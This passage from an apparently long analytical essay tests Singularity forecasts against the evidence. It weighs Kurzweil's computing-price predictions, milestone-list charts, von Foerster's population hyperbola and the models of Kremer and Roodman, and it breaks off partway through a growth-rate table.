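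After 1945 the two records are closer. Nordhaus found that the price of computing fell by 37 per cent a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64 per cent a year afterwards, which shortens the doubling time from 1.9 years to 1.1. Progress therefore accelerated somewhat within the computer age, but unevenly, slowing for three decades before it jumped in the mid-1980s.

The timing of the jumps only partly fits the theory of paradigms. The jump around 1945 fits it well, since electronic machines replaced mechanical ones then. But the second jump came in the middle of the integrated-circuit era, which included both the slowest and the fastest decades after the war. Nordhaus stresses that the gains of the three decades before 2006 came from improving a single technology, the microprocessor that Intel introduced in 1971.

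Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) give Kurzweil more support in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They tested six long series on data storage, bandwidth and speed of computation, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They could reject plain exponential growth at statistically significant levels in all six, but could not reject growth with shrinking doubling times.

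That is good evidence that information technology improved faster in the late twentieth century than in the nineteenth. It is weaker evidence for a law of steady acceleration, because a series that grew slowly until 1945 and quickly afterwards would also fail a test for plain exponential growth. To distinguish one or two jumps in the growth rate from continuous acceleration, we need to know whether the doubling time kept shrinking after 2000.

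### How have Kurzweil's forecasts done?

Kurzweil's forecasts were specific enough to check. He estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected a supercomputer to reach this speed by 2010, and $1,000 worth of computing to reach it around 2023.

The supercomputer forecast was off by only about three years, which is impressive for a forecast made 12 years ahead. China's Tianhe-2 passed 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on the standard speed test in 2013.

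Kurzweil also wrote that Moore's law would end "no later than the year 2019", because transistor features would by then be only a few atoms wide. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the online magazine Edge, he accepted that it would end in about 12 years. Similar predictions were common. In *Moore's Law hitting the wall in 10 years*, Finney (2002) passed on to the Extropians list a trade-press warning that current chip technology had about a decade left and no successor in sight.

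All these dates were too early. Moore's law has slowed but not ended. The chip in Nvidia's best GeForce graphics card had about 12 billion transistors in early 2017 and 92 billion in January 2025, a doubling about every 2.7 years. The newer chip is also larger, but Moore had counted larger chips as part of the trend since 1975.

The forecast for $1,000 of computing was much less accurate. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card cost $1,999 at its launch in January 2025 and could do about 105 trillion calculations per second with 32-bit numbers. That is 5 × 10¹³ calculations per second for $1,000, about 1/380 of what Kurzweil expected for 2023.

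We can make a fairer comparison by counting simpler calculations. Kurzweil assumed that from 2000 onwards people would mostly want neural network calculations, and that these would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. He was right that they would become very important, and modern chips do them at very low precision. Nvidia advertised 3,352 trillion operations per second for the same card, using 4-bit numbers and assuming that the chip can skip many of the zeros. On that count, $1,000 bought 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, still too few by a factor of 12.

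| Kurzweil's forecast | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer does 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2010 | Reached in 2013 |
| Moore's law ends | By 2019 | Slower, but still going in 2025 |
| $1,000 buys 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second | About 2023 | In 2025, 5 × 10¹³ (32-bit) or 1.7 × 10¹⁵ (4-bit) |
| $1,000 buys 1.1 × 10¹⁷ (from his formula) | 2026 | Needs 2,100 times (32-bit) or 65 times (4-bit) what the 2025 card offered |
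| One cent buys 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2037 | Still open |
| $1,000 buys 2 × 10²⁶, his figure for all human brains together | About 2049 | Still open |

Computing per dollar missed his prediction for 2023 because it grew more slowly than a steady doubling every year. The value on his curve for 2000 is about 23 doublings below one human brain, so that constant pace would have reached the predicted level in 2023 even without double exponential growth.

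The doubling time had stopped shrinking well before then. HumanProgress' *vastly cheaper computation* gives the price of a gigaflop, a billion calculations per second, as $18.7 million in 1984, $640 in 2000 and $0.03 in late 2017. The price halved about every 1.1 years up to 2000 and every 1.2 years after that. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) accounts for new types of chip and cloud computing, and finds that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s.

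Nvidia's launch prices suggest that the slowdown was severe for ordinary calculations. Per dollar, the best GeForce card of January 2025 did only 3.2 times as many 32-bit calculations per second as the best one of March 2017, so the doubling time was about 4.6 years. If we count 4-bit operations for the newer card, the gain is about 100-fold and the doubling time is 1.2 years. But Kurzweil's curve was already rising at least that fast in 2000, and much of the gain came from using shorter numbers, which engineers can't keep doing for much longer because a number needs at least one bit.

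A longer doubling time also makes Kurzweil's remaining dates less reliable. He argued that even large errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power would shift them by only a few years. This is true if computing power doubles every year, because a tenfold error then shifts the dates by 3.3 years. If it doubles every 4.6 years, the same error shifts them by 15 years.

The old rate was never certain to last. Arnold Kling, an economist who wrote about Tuomi's paper, pointed out that doubling times might be closer to three years, which would greatly change forecasts as long as Kurzweil's. If computing power doubled every three years from the value on Kurzweil's curve for 2000, it would match one human brain in 2069 instead of 2023.

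### From cheaper computing to faster progress

Even if computing had stayed on Kurzweil's curve, we would still need to know what this meant for progress in general. Nordhaus offers some of the control data that Maroney wanted. Electricity became cheaper relative to wages by 6 per cent a year in the half-century after its introduction, and computing power by 47 per cent a year in the six decades after the Second World War. Computing is exceptional by this measure, so Maroney was wrong to suspect that its curve might look like any other new technology's. But how fast something gets cheaper is a poor guide to how much it matters. It would be odd to conclude from these rates that computers changed life many times faster than electric light, motors and refrigeration did.

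Nordhaus also estimated how much computing power was available for each hour that Americans worked. In 1900 it was about a thousandth of what one person could do by hand. By the middle of the century it equalled one person, and by 2005 it equalled a trillion people. Workers did not become a trillion times more productive, because people use computing for less valuable things as it gets cheaper. Nordhaus thought that the value of an extra unit had probably fallen about as fast as its price.

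He argued that the effect of computers on the economy depends on how fast they improve and on their share of the capital stock. That share was 23 times larger in 2000 than in 1945, so the same rate of improvement did far more for the economy in 2000. This is a better argument for acceleration than the one from shrinking doubling times. Computing could keep speeding up the economy even if computers improved at a constant rate, provided that people devoted a growing share of their wealth to them. But that share cannot rise forever, and other things can hold growth back in the meantime. Coyle and Hampton note that productivity growth slowed in many countries from the mid-2000s, about a decade before computing costs began to fall more slowly.

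Besides his graphs of computing power, Kurzweil presented similar ones for memory, communications and DNA sequencing. He also believed that the overall rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every decade, a claim that needs its own evidence. Other writers have taken the argument much further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* quotes a book that calls almost every part of medicine an information technology "and therefore on an exponential trajectory". This does not follow, because faster computers can speed up the analysis of a drug trial but not the patients' response to the drug.

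Dror Poleg's *The Price of Compute Collapsed. The Price of Labor Didn't* compares the best price of 32-bit computing up to 2025 with the cost of employing people. Computing became vastly cheaper while labour became more expensive, but Poleg warns that the two units are not equivalent and that the gap between their prices does not measure whether machines can replace workers. Kurzweil likewise regarded hardware as necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence.

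Computing power is more relevant as an ingredient of machine intelligence, which is how Vinge used it. Here the failure of Kurzweil's price forecast mattered less than one might expect, because the leading AI models of 2026 do not run on $1,000 computers. Their developers have spent enormous sums to train them on many thousands of chips in data centres. In Kurzweil's model, this higher spending (N) made up for slow growth in computing power per dollar (V).

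## Do major innovations arrive at shorter and shorter intervals?

Kurzweil claims that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. His claim is about technology as a whole, so graphs of computing power cannot settle it. As evidence, he used lists of major events, ranging from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. He measured the gap between each event and the next, as Sandberg did with advances in physics.

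Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, drew the best-known chart of this kind and called it "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the years until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so the chart can show the two billion years between the first life and cells with nuclei as well as the 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line.

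A straight line rising at 45 degrees on this chart means that each gap between events is the same fraction of the earlier event's age. This is the hyperbolic pattern described earlier, not exponential growth. If the fraction is a half, an event 1,000 years ago is followed by others 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and by infinitely many more before the present. The pattern's fixed date T is the year from which the author counts backwards.

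### Two forecasts from one set of dates

Most of Kurzweil's data came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who drew the opposite conclusion. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) collected 13 lists of turning points in the history of the universe, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History, and a list that the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer drew up for him. Modis sorted their 302 dates into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) gives the last five as the Renaissance (about 1460); the industrial revolution (1777); modern physics, electricity and the car (1900); DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy (1950); and the internet (1995). The gaps between them are about 316, 123, 50 and 45 years.

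Modis wanted to measure complexity, which has no standard unit. He defined the importance of a milestone, I, as the complexity it adds, ΔC, multiplied by the time until the next milestone, ΔT. He then assumed that all his milestones were equally important:

I = ΔC × ΔT, so ΔC = I/ΔT

If the gap between milestones halves, the added complexity (ΔC) doubles. But ΔC is calculated as the reciprocal of the gap, not measured separately, and the result depends on the milestones being equally important. In Modis's own list of 25 milestones, the last of the 13 lists, the first orangutan has the same weight as the industrial revolution.

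He fitted two curves to ΔC, using the milestone's number, x, in place of its date. One was the exponential e^(ax + b), on which each gap is 47 per cent as long as the one before. The other was the bell-shaped curve

Ma / [(1 + e^(−a(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(a(x − x₀)))]

which gives the growth rate of a logistic process with a ceiling of M. It peaks at milestone number x₀, and the best fit put that peak at 27.89, or about 1990.

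Modis preferred the logistic curve, partly because it fitted better, with a "confidence level" of 70 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the exponential. Each figure is the probability that random error would produce a fit at least this poor if that curve were true, and neither is low enough to rule out its curve. The curves also differ only at the most recent milestones, for which Modis had only one list and chose the margins of error arbitrarily.

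The forecasts, however, are very different:

| Milestone after the internet | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2008 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Later ones | infinitely many by about 2020 | further and further apart |

Kurzweil plotted the same clusters and took them as support for a Singularity. The exponential forecast has since failed. In an update twenty years after the original paper, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that none of the three milestones due by 2018 had appeared. This counts against extending the line through the milestones, but not against Kurzweil's own date for the Singularity, 2045.

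Modis's forecast is not doing well either. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet. If so, it arrived at least eight years earlier than the logistic fit predicted. It also came at most 30 years after the internet, which came 45 years after the milestone before it, so the gaps on Modis's own list are still shrinking.

Modis's turning point has also moved. In 2002 he thought the slowdown had begun around 1990, but in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), which uses milestones from fire to AI, he wrote that the rise in novelty "may soon begin slowing". Both estimates put the peak close to the year of writing, so the peak may be a product of his method.

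Other lists give other answers. Sandberg describes a formula by the astronomer Gerald Hawkins for the dates of "mindsteps", or fundamental shifts in human thinking:

Mₙ = −30,629 + 98,048 (1/4 + 1/4² + … + 1/4ⁿ)

Hawkins's formula for the dates of major innovations starts in about 30,600 BC and then gives roughly 6100 BC, AD 11, 1543 and 1926, with each gap a quarter as long as the one before. It puts the next steps in 2021, 2045 and 2051, with infinitely many more by 2053. Hawkins based the formula on only five points, and it has three adjustable numbers, so even a close fit would show very little.

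Sandberg also reports two studies that found a slowdown. D. J. LePoire fitted a logistic curve to advances in physics and put its midpoint in 1925. Robert Aunger studied transitions in how systems control flows of energy. He found that the gaps between these transitions had shrunk over history but levelled off during the last century, which he thought ruled out a technological Singularity.

### Do the lists agree independently?

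Kurzweil's main defence was that the straight line "does not depend on my particular selection of events". He showed 15 lists, all with the same trend. If their authors had worked independently, this would be good evidence, because 15 people are unlikely to share the same quirks.

Modis (2006) replied in *The Singularity Myth* that the lists were not independent. Fourteen came from his own articles. One of these consisted of his own guesses, and another was Boyer's list, to which he had added the dates. The other twelve had heavily influenced both. Another of the fourteen was a class assignment that a biology professor had put online. The fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others, so Kurzweil had counted the same evidence twice. Modis also wrote that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously", which applies to his own logistic curve as much as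 to Kurzweil's line.

A bigger problem with the raw data that Modis printed in 2002 is that only four of the 12 lists by other people name any event after 1400, and only Boyer's and Sagan's name any after 1750. Most of the others stop with the appearance of humans. The lists so overlap mainly on fossils, apes and stone tools, while the twentieth-century milestones come almost entirely from Modis. A forecast needs evidence of whether innovation has kept speeding up since the industrial revolution, and the lists can't provide it.

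Some of the dates are also badly wrong. One list dates the invention of writing to 40,000 years ago, while others date it to about 5,000 years ago. An error that large hardly shows on a chart covering billions of years.

The lists also start in a way that favors a pattern of acceleration. Modis treated the Big Bang, the first particles and the first atoms as one milestone. If he had separated them, the gaps would have grown at first, because particles formed almost immediately and atoms only after several hundred thousand years. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, describes cosmic development as slowing down for a few billion years after the Big Bang. Modis's assumption that a single law of acceleration applies to the whole history of the universe is therefore doubtful.

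### Steady change can look like acceleration

All the lists could also share the bias towards recent events that Sandberg warned about. To see the effect, suppose that real change is steady, with one important event every year. Nobody can list them all, so people remember one event from a year ago, one from 2 years ago, one from 4 years ago, and so on, doubling each time. The table shows some of the events someone would remember in 1500 and in 2000.

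| Age of event (years) | Gap to next event (years) | Date, for someone in 1500 | Date, for someone in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 256 | 988 | 1488 |
| 256 | 128 | 1244 | 1744 |
| 128 | 64 | 1372 | 1872 |
| 64 | 32 | 1436 | 1936 |
| 32 | 16 | 1468 | 1968 |
| 16 | 8 | 1484 | 1984 |
| 8 | 4 | 1492 | 1992 |

The gap from each event to the next is half the earlier event's age, so both people would get a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's chart. Each would see history speeding up towards their own time. The full list made in 1500 has seven events from the fifteenth century, while the full list made in 2000 has only one.

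In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested this explanation for a pattern he himself had found. He measured time in 80-year lifetimes and placed great events 512, 256, 128 lifetimes before 2040, and so on. His list began with modern humans spreading from Africa and reached the Web half a lifetime before 2040. He warned that he might have picked events to suit his wishes, since he was born in 1963 and hoped to witness the convergence.

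Schmidhuber also imagined a historian in 1525 who noticed that Western printing dated from around 1444, that Europeans reached America 48 years later, and that the Reformation followed after another 24. If the gaps kept halving, they would shrink to zero by 1540. He pointed out that Kurzweil's historians were all contemporary and so presumably had similar biases.

Modis eventually accepted this possibility, concluding in his 2012 chapter that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern in his milestones. He recalled being told that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet, and wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now would even know what Facebook was.

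The lists also give different dates for when the gaps reach zero. Modis's exponential fit gives about 2020, Schmidhuber's list 2040 and Hawkins's formula 2053. Richard Coren, whose list of 13 events Modis analysed separately, counted backwards from 2140. Measured from that date, his events fit a regular pattern well, with each on average about 4.5 times as old as the next. These dates span about 120 years, which is a very large range for a forecast about the twenty-first century, though too small to see on a chart that starts with the Big Bang.

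Recency bias cannot fully explain why major innovations seem to arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. Archaeologists find very similar stone tools in layers hundreds of thousands of years apart, which shows that technology changed much more slowly in the Stone Age than in recent centuries. But a straight line on the chart adds little to what we already knew, because we would expect to see one whether or not change was still accelerating.

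### Is the Singularity always near?

The writer Kevin Kelly made a related objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 post on his blog, The Technium. The line on Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years short of the present, and when the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, the Singularity seemed to be happening already. Kelly argued that anyone who drew the chart, at any time, would have found the Singularity happening then. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, he would have found a Singularity due that year. Kelly called the Singularity "a traveling mirage" and reposted the essay twenty years later because he still thought so.

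Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He agreed with Kelly that nobody can extend a straight line this way on a logarithmic time axis, and said the chart was only meant to show that paradigm shifts had accelerated in the past. This reply is fair, but it is a large concession, because it means that "Countdown to Singularity" cannot be used to predict when a Singularity will happen.

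Kelly's argument works for exponential curves on ordinary axes, such as Broderick's "Spike", but not for a fixed list of events. If we remove everything after 1500 from Modis's milestones and count backwards from that year, the last two gaps are 997 and 901 years. Someone with this list in 1500 would have seen the gaps almost stop shrinking. For Franklin to get a straight line ending in his own time, his list would have had to include recent events that later generations dropped, so Kelly's objection depends on recency bias.

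A list actually compiled in 1500 or 1800 could test this. If its gaps kept shrinking until the date it was compiled, that would point to memory as the cause. If they stopped shrinking towards the end, the later acceleration would look more real. The lists that Modis and Kurzweil used cannot provide this test because they all date from the last decades of the twentieth century or later.

### A century of progress in 25 years

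In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil turned the doubling of progress every decade into a forecast. People would see a century of progress, measured at the rate of 2001, in only 25 years, and about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century. We get these figures if we count each decade at the rate it reaches at its end:

10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100 years of progress in 25 years

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress in a century

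This counts too much, because the rate reaches double its starting value only at the end of the first decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the progress made in t years is

(10/ln 2) × (2^(t/10) − 1)

which gives about 67 years of progress in 25 years and 14,800 in a century. A full century of progress would take about 30 years instead of 25. The assumed doubling time matters far more than the method of counting. If the rate doubled every 20 years, the twenty-first century would bring only about 900 years of progress.

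Kurzweil's 2005 book repeats the claim of a century of progress in 25 years. It also forecasts 20 years of progress by 2014 and another 20 by 2021. This forecast is much closer to smooth growth, which gives 40 years of progress by about 2019.

The milestones give little support to a doubling every decade. At that pace, the years from 1950 to 1995 should have contained 22 times as much progress as the years from 1900 to 1950. In Modis's data, each of these periods ends with one new milestone, and he assumed all milestones were equally important.

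The first forecast was for about 2026, and it is hard to check because nobody has defined a unit of progress. But Kurzweil estimated that the whole twentieth century amounted to about 25 years of progress at the 2001 rate, a figure he later lowered to 20. A century of progress by 2026 would therefore be four or five times the technological change of the entire twentieth century. That century brought aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear weapons, computers and the Web. Smartphones, gene editing and AI are important, but they have not yet changed the world four or five times as much as those did.

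Modis's milestones give a similar result. He counted three between 1900 and 1995, so the forecast would require 12 to 15 more by 2026, and so far he has added only AI. AI may well turn out to be far more important than the internet, as a defender of Kurzweil could argue, but that argument would depend on what AI can do rather than on the dates of past inventions.

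## Has the world economy grown faster as it has grown larger?

Unlike lists of milestones, records of population and output don't require anyone to decide which events were important. Finney recommended this kind of evidence to Maroney in 2001, but the approach goes back to November 1960, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, predicted in *Science* that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that day was von Foerster's birthday. The choice of day was a joke, but the year came from serious curve fitting.

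Most animals compete harder as they become more crowded, so their numbers follow something like a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might then be better at overcoming nature, and its growth rate would rise with its size, N:

N′/N = aN^(1/k)

The solution is N = C/(T − t)^k, which is the hyperbola described earlier when k is 1. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and got

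N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from this curve by only 7 per cent, which is a very good fit for a formula with three adjustable numbers. No exponential could have matched it, because the doubling time fell so much. At the average growth rate between AD 1 and 1600, population would have doubled about every 950 years, but by 1960 it was doubling in less than 40.

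The three scientists gave a margin of error of five and a half years, but the date was less certain than that suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the formula, shows that a date near 2100 also fits reasonably well if k is 1.17.

The table compares their formula with later estimates of world population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
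| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

Population stayed ahead of the formula for three decades. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, halfway to doomsday. Yet the growth rate had peaked in 1968, at 2.1 per cent a year. The formula required only 1.7 per cent at that point, so population had built up a lead. That lead took about 25 years to disappear, so anyone who watched only the total would have noticed the slowdown a generation late.

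The formula would have failed soon in any case. By about 1987 it required population to double within 20 years, which is close to the fastest that births alone can achieve. By the end of 2025 it required a doubling every six months (Shendruk 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*).

Growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected society to find a way to control its numbers. Von Foerster's paper called for a "peoplo-stat" that would keep the average family at just over two children. The United Nations now puts the world average at about 2.2 births per woman, so the world has nearly reached that target, mostly without enforcement.

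### Why more people might mean faster growth

Von Foerster and his colleagues had little economic theory behind their formula. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) supplied some by combining two ideas. One is Thomas Malthus's claim that population rises to the number that existing technology can support. The other is that a larger population contains more potential inventors, while an invention costs the same to make however many people use it.

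Let Y be output, A the level of technology and p the population. The amount of land is fixed, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much extra workers add to output. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Output is Y = Ap^α. Because land is fixed, doubling the number of workers less than doubles output.
2. Output per person is therefore y = A/p^(1−α), which falls as population rises.
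3. Population grows when y is above a subsistence level, ȳ, and shrinks when it is below. If population adjusts quickly, y stays at ȳ, so p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)).
4. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and each invention improves technology by a certain percentage. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population: A′/A = gp, where g is research productivity per person.
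5. From step 3, the growth rate of population is 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology: p′/p = (A′/A)/(1−α).
6. Putting steps 4 and 5 together gives p′/p = gp/(1−α), or p′ = [g/(1−α)]p².

Population therefore grows in proportion to its own square, so its growth over time follows a hyperbola. This relationship applies to the world, or to any region that shares its inventions. It does not imply that large countries should be richer than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology from all over the world.

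The model also offers a possible reason for the pattern to end. In reality, population takes time to adjust, so when technology improves fast enough, population falls behind and incomes rise. Kremer assumed that people have more children as they escape poverty but fewer once they become rich, so population growth eventually slows even without a shortage of food or land. Growth did slow after 1968, but Kremer already knew this when he built the slowdown into his model, so the model did not predict it.

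### Testing the model

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. He found that larger populations grew faster, which should not have happened if technology improved independently of population. In his simplest regression, each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth per year, and population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates.

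This result is not fully independent of von Foerster's, because both studies found roughly the same curve in much the same history. If we start from 3 billion people in 1960 and apply Kremer's figure, population would become infinite in about 2023.

We can learn little about ancient times from the regression either. Kremer's source gives a population of 5 million for 5000 BC, so 0.52 points per billion implies growth of 0.0026 per cent a year. The growth rate in his data is 0.034 per cent, about 13 times as high. Both rates are so close to zero that the difference hardly affects the fit, which depends mainly on the past few centuries.

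Kremer's other test compared five regions that the rising sea separated when the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them around 1500. The table gives his figures, along with the population densities his model predicts when it is set to match the Old World.

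| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities and farming, Australia had hunter-gatherers, and the Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools like the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that four regions would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24, or one time in 120 with Flinders Island included.

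This is some of the best evidence for the link between population and ideas, because it does not rely on a long series of guesses about growth rates. However, a larger land mass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain much of the difference. The model also predicts the order of the land masses better than their population densities. It predicts about a sixth of the estimated density in the Americas, and to match the Old World, Kremer had to make the effect of population on growth about six times as strong as in his regression. The test supports the claim that more people produce more ideas, but gives little support for precisely hyperbolic growth.

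### World product before anyone measured it

A technological Singularity would presumably show up more in output than in population. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), the economist Brad De Long published a series of estimates of world product, the total value of goods and services produced in the world in a year. He calculated them by multiplying Kremer's population figures by estimates of income per person.

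For the years since 1820, he could use Angus Maddison's estimates of incomes, which were based on historical records. For earlier years, he had to infer incomes from population growth. Between 1820 and the Second World War, population grew faster when incomes were higher, and each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He assumed that the same relationship had held in all earlier years.

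De Long's early figures therefore contain no separate evidence about output. For example, his series shows income per person rising by 23 per cent between 1300 and 1340. This rise comes from an estimate that population grew from 360 million to 370 million, not from any record of wages or harvests, and the difference is far smaller than the likely error in either number. If the population estimates accelerate, De Long's world product has to accelerate too, so it cannot confirm those estimates.

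De Long also adjusted for new kinds of goods. He estimated that three-quarters of spending in the 1990s went to goods that had not existed in 1800, and "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied growth since then by four. This raised the increase in world product between 1800 and 2000 from 59-fold to 234-fold. He published both versions, and the figures below use the one without this adjustment.

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* used this series to estimate when growth would become infinite. The estimate depended on which period the data came from. Data from the first five centuries AD gave a date between 1700 and 2000, data from 500 to 1000 gave about 2100, and data from 1300 to 1950 gave the late twentieth century.

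### Adding chance to the curve

Plagues, wars and lucky inventions keep growth from following a smooth curve. In 2001, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried to account for some of this irregularity. As Sandberg describes, they fitted population, output and financial data with curves that rise towards infinity while swinging up and down faster and faster. They estimated that the curves would reach infinity around 2052, and interpreted this as a sign of an abrupt change to a new regime. Because a slowdown can be fitted as one more downswing, a good fit is weaker evidence for their model.

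David Roodman (2020) of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, modeled world product, y, as tending to grow at a rate proportional to y^B. Continual random shocks push it up or down, and each shock affects everything that follows. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, and world product reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, using data from 10,000 BC to 2019.

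He then ran the model thousands of times. Some of the simulated histories that started in 10,000 BC took off thousands of years before ours, and others thousands of years later. The median date at which their output became infinite was 1527. For simulations that started in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

This range covers chance and estimation error within the model, but not the possibility that the model is wrong. Roodman tested that possibility by fitting the model to the data up to each date and checking how well it forecast the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulations, and all four figures since 1990 were unusually low. The model therefore underestimates growth during the industrial revolution and overestimates it in recent decades. With his value of B, a smooth curve that becomes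 infinite in 2047 would have been growing by 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, about twice the actual rate.

Roodman's work on the theory is more persuasive than the date. Economists often follow Robert Solow in assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, independent of the economy, which keeps growth steady. Roodman asked what happens if people can invest in technology as they invest in factories. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles all four inputs, output quadruples, because there are twice as many resources and people use them twice as well. Investment is now four times as large, so each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36.

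Growth accelerates in this example because investment improves technology as well as adding resources. But when Roodman added natural resources that production uses up to the same kind of model, output soared and then crashed. He concluded that the infinity is best understood as a sign of instability rather than a forecast.

### Steady acceleration or a few jumps?

The researcher Ben Garfinkel thought the historical evidence was too weak to support these models. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he examined the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He accepted that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He thought a single transition from slow to fast growth explained the evidence at least as well.

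Garfinkel's main objection was to the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Archaeologists have tried to estimate ancient populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. Garfinkel considered these estimates better grounded, but they fitted the hyperbola poorly. He also thought that Kremer overstated innovation's role in early growth, much of which came from clearing land and the spread of crops and animals.

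Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the same discussion. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were very unreliable and that a 50 per cent error in the AD 1 population could remove the apparent acceleration after that date. But he thought this took away only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. The much better data since 1500 show growth speeding up over several centuries, which a simple switch between constant rates does not explain. He also thought it inconsistent to reject old population figures as guesswork while relying on the traditional idea of separate agricultural and industrial revolutions.

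Christiano offered a simple check on whether growth accelerated before the modern era. If the economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have made it about 13,000 times larger, which is far too much, so growth must have been slower before AD 1. But if the economy only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is quite possible. The case for acceleration before the modern era therefore depends on how much the economy grew in the centuries after AD 1, which nobody knows.

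Garfinkel answered that growth would also accelerate after 1500 if there had been a transition lasting a few centuries. Part of the rise in population might have been a one-off effect of potatoes and maize arriving from the Americas.

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. B is 1 if the growth rate is proportional to size, but any B above zero eventually leads to infinity. The objection is strong, because Garfinkel's own fit to population figures up to 1700 gave a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range rules out Kremer's value of 1, but it includes both exponential growth (B = 0) and substantial acceleration.

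Roodman also accepted that growth might have accelerated in bursts, as his own model's failure to fit nineteenth-century growth suggests. We can be confident that the world economy grew much faster in 1950 than in 1500, and faster in 1500 than in the Stone Age. We do not know whether growth accelerated steadily or in a few jumps. Hanson's rival model, which uses separate growth modes, is one way to describe such jumps.

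### The slowdown since 1970

The data since 1970 are much better, and they are evidence against the hyperbola. The table uses De Long's figures up to 1990. For 2000 to 2019 it uses Roodman's estimate that world product doubled, with population figures from the United Nations. The last row combines the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 estimate of growth in 2025 with the UN's figure for population. The sources measure output somewhat differently, so small differences between them mean little.

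| Period | World product, growth per year | Population, growth per year | Product per person, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.06% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
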